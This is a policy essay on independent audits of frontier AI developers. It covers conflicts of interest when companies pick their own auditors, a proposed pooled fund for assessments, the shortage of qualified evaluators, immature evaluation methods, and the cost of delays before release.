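Most arrangements so far let the developer pick its own reviewer. This matters even when all the auditors are honest. Suppose five accredited auditors each have an even chance of objecting to a safety claim, independently of one another. A developer that can consult all five in private has about a 97% chance of finding at least one who doesn't object. If someone else assigns one of the five at random, the chance of getting an auditor who doesn't object falls to 50%.

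Brundage and colleagues would limit this with standard contract terms, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want to explore payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a scheme in which AI companies would pay into a common fund. The fund, not the company under review, would select and pay the assessor. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is about 10 million dollars for a company that spent 19 billion and 50 million for one that spent 100 billion. The paper compares these sums to the average audit fee of a large American company.

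Under the proposal, an independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate after a set period so that none grows too close to one client. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. The proposal cites Arthur Andersen as a warning. The firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. The manufacturers of Grenfell Tower's cladding and insulation likewise paid the bodies that tested and certified their products.

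The plan has some weaknesses. A levy on capital spending would charge a company that builds its own data centres more than one that rents the same computing power. Koivula and Tlaie also propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, start the fund and supply the first money. If the Forum also chose the board, the developers would still have some influence over who reviewed them, though less than each has now. The scheme is also voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessor could stop paying unless a law required it to continue.

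An evaluator can also depend on a developer for business other than the audit. NPR reports that Accenture, which owns Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. Neither company's press release about the evaluation partnership addressed the possible conflict. The arrangement has the same structure as Andersen's with Enron, which bought audits from Andersen and could withdraw its other business, though this does not show that the evaluators will go easy on Anthropic.

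### Scarce evaluators and immature methods

If a law required outside review of every frontier model tomorrow, there would be too few reviewers. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigned for verification organisations, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, pointed out that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its people have close personal relationships with them.

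The scarcity of qualified evaluators also makes the safeguards for independence harder to apply. Rotation requires a second qualified evaluator, and waiting periods temporarily remove experienced people from the pool. In a specialty such as biological weapons, a strict rule on conflicts of interest could leave nobody to do the review. A developer that had signed the EU code could then use its exception for signatories that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one.

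Legislators can delay the audit requirement, as Illinois did by setting a 2028 start, rather than drop it, as California did. Delay seems better because few people will train as AI auditors or invest in an audit firm without some assurance of customers. But companies will release many models before the Illinois requirement takes effect.

The evaluation methods are also at an early stage. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that assessing several AI systems working together is "a mess". If a law requires companies to pass an audit before the tests are informative, auditors may certify only that the company completed a list of procedures. Brundage and colleagues list this risk among their own concerns.

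The objection is strong against auditors who claim to certify that a model is safe, but weaker against those who do narrower checks. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests it reported, that it released the same model it tested, and that its safeguards are switched on. An auditor does not need a mature science of evaluation to discover that filters are off, as Anthropic's were for some contractors.

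Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, if Koivula and Tlaie's figures are roughly right. Delay is the more serious problem. Giving evaluators 20 business days adds about four weeks to a release if the company waits until the model is finished to start the evaluation, and it may lose customers to competitors that don't wait. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators, and that only a legal mandate covering how extensive the evaluations must be would change this. A mandate would also apply to competitors, which would remove part of the commercial disadvantage of waiting.
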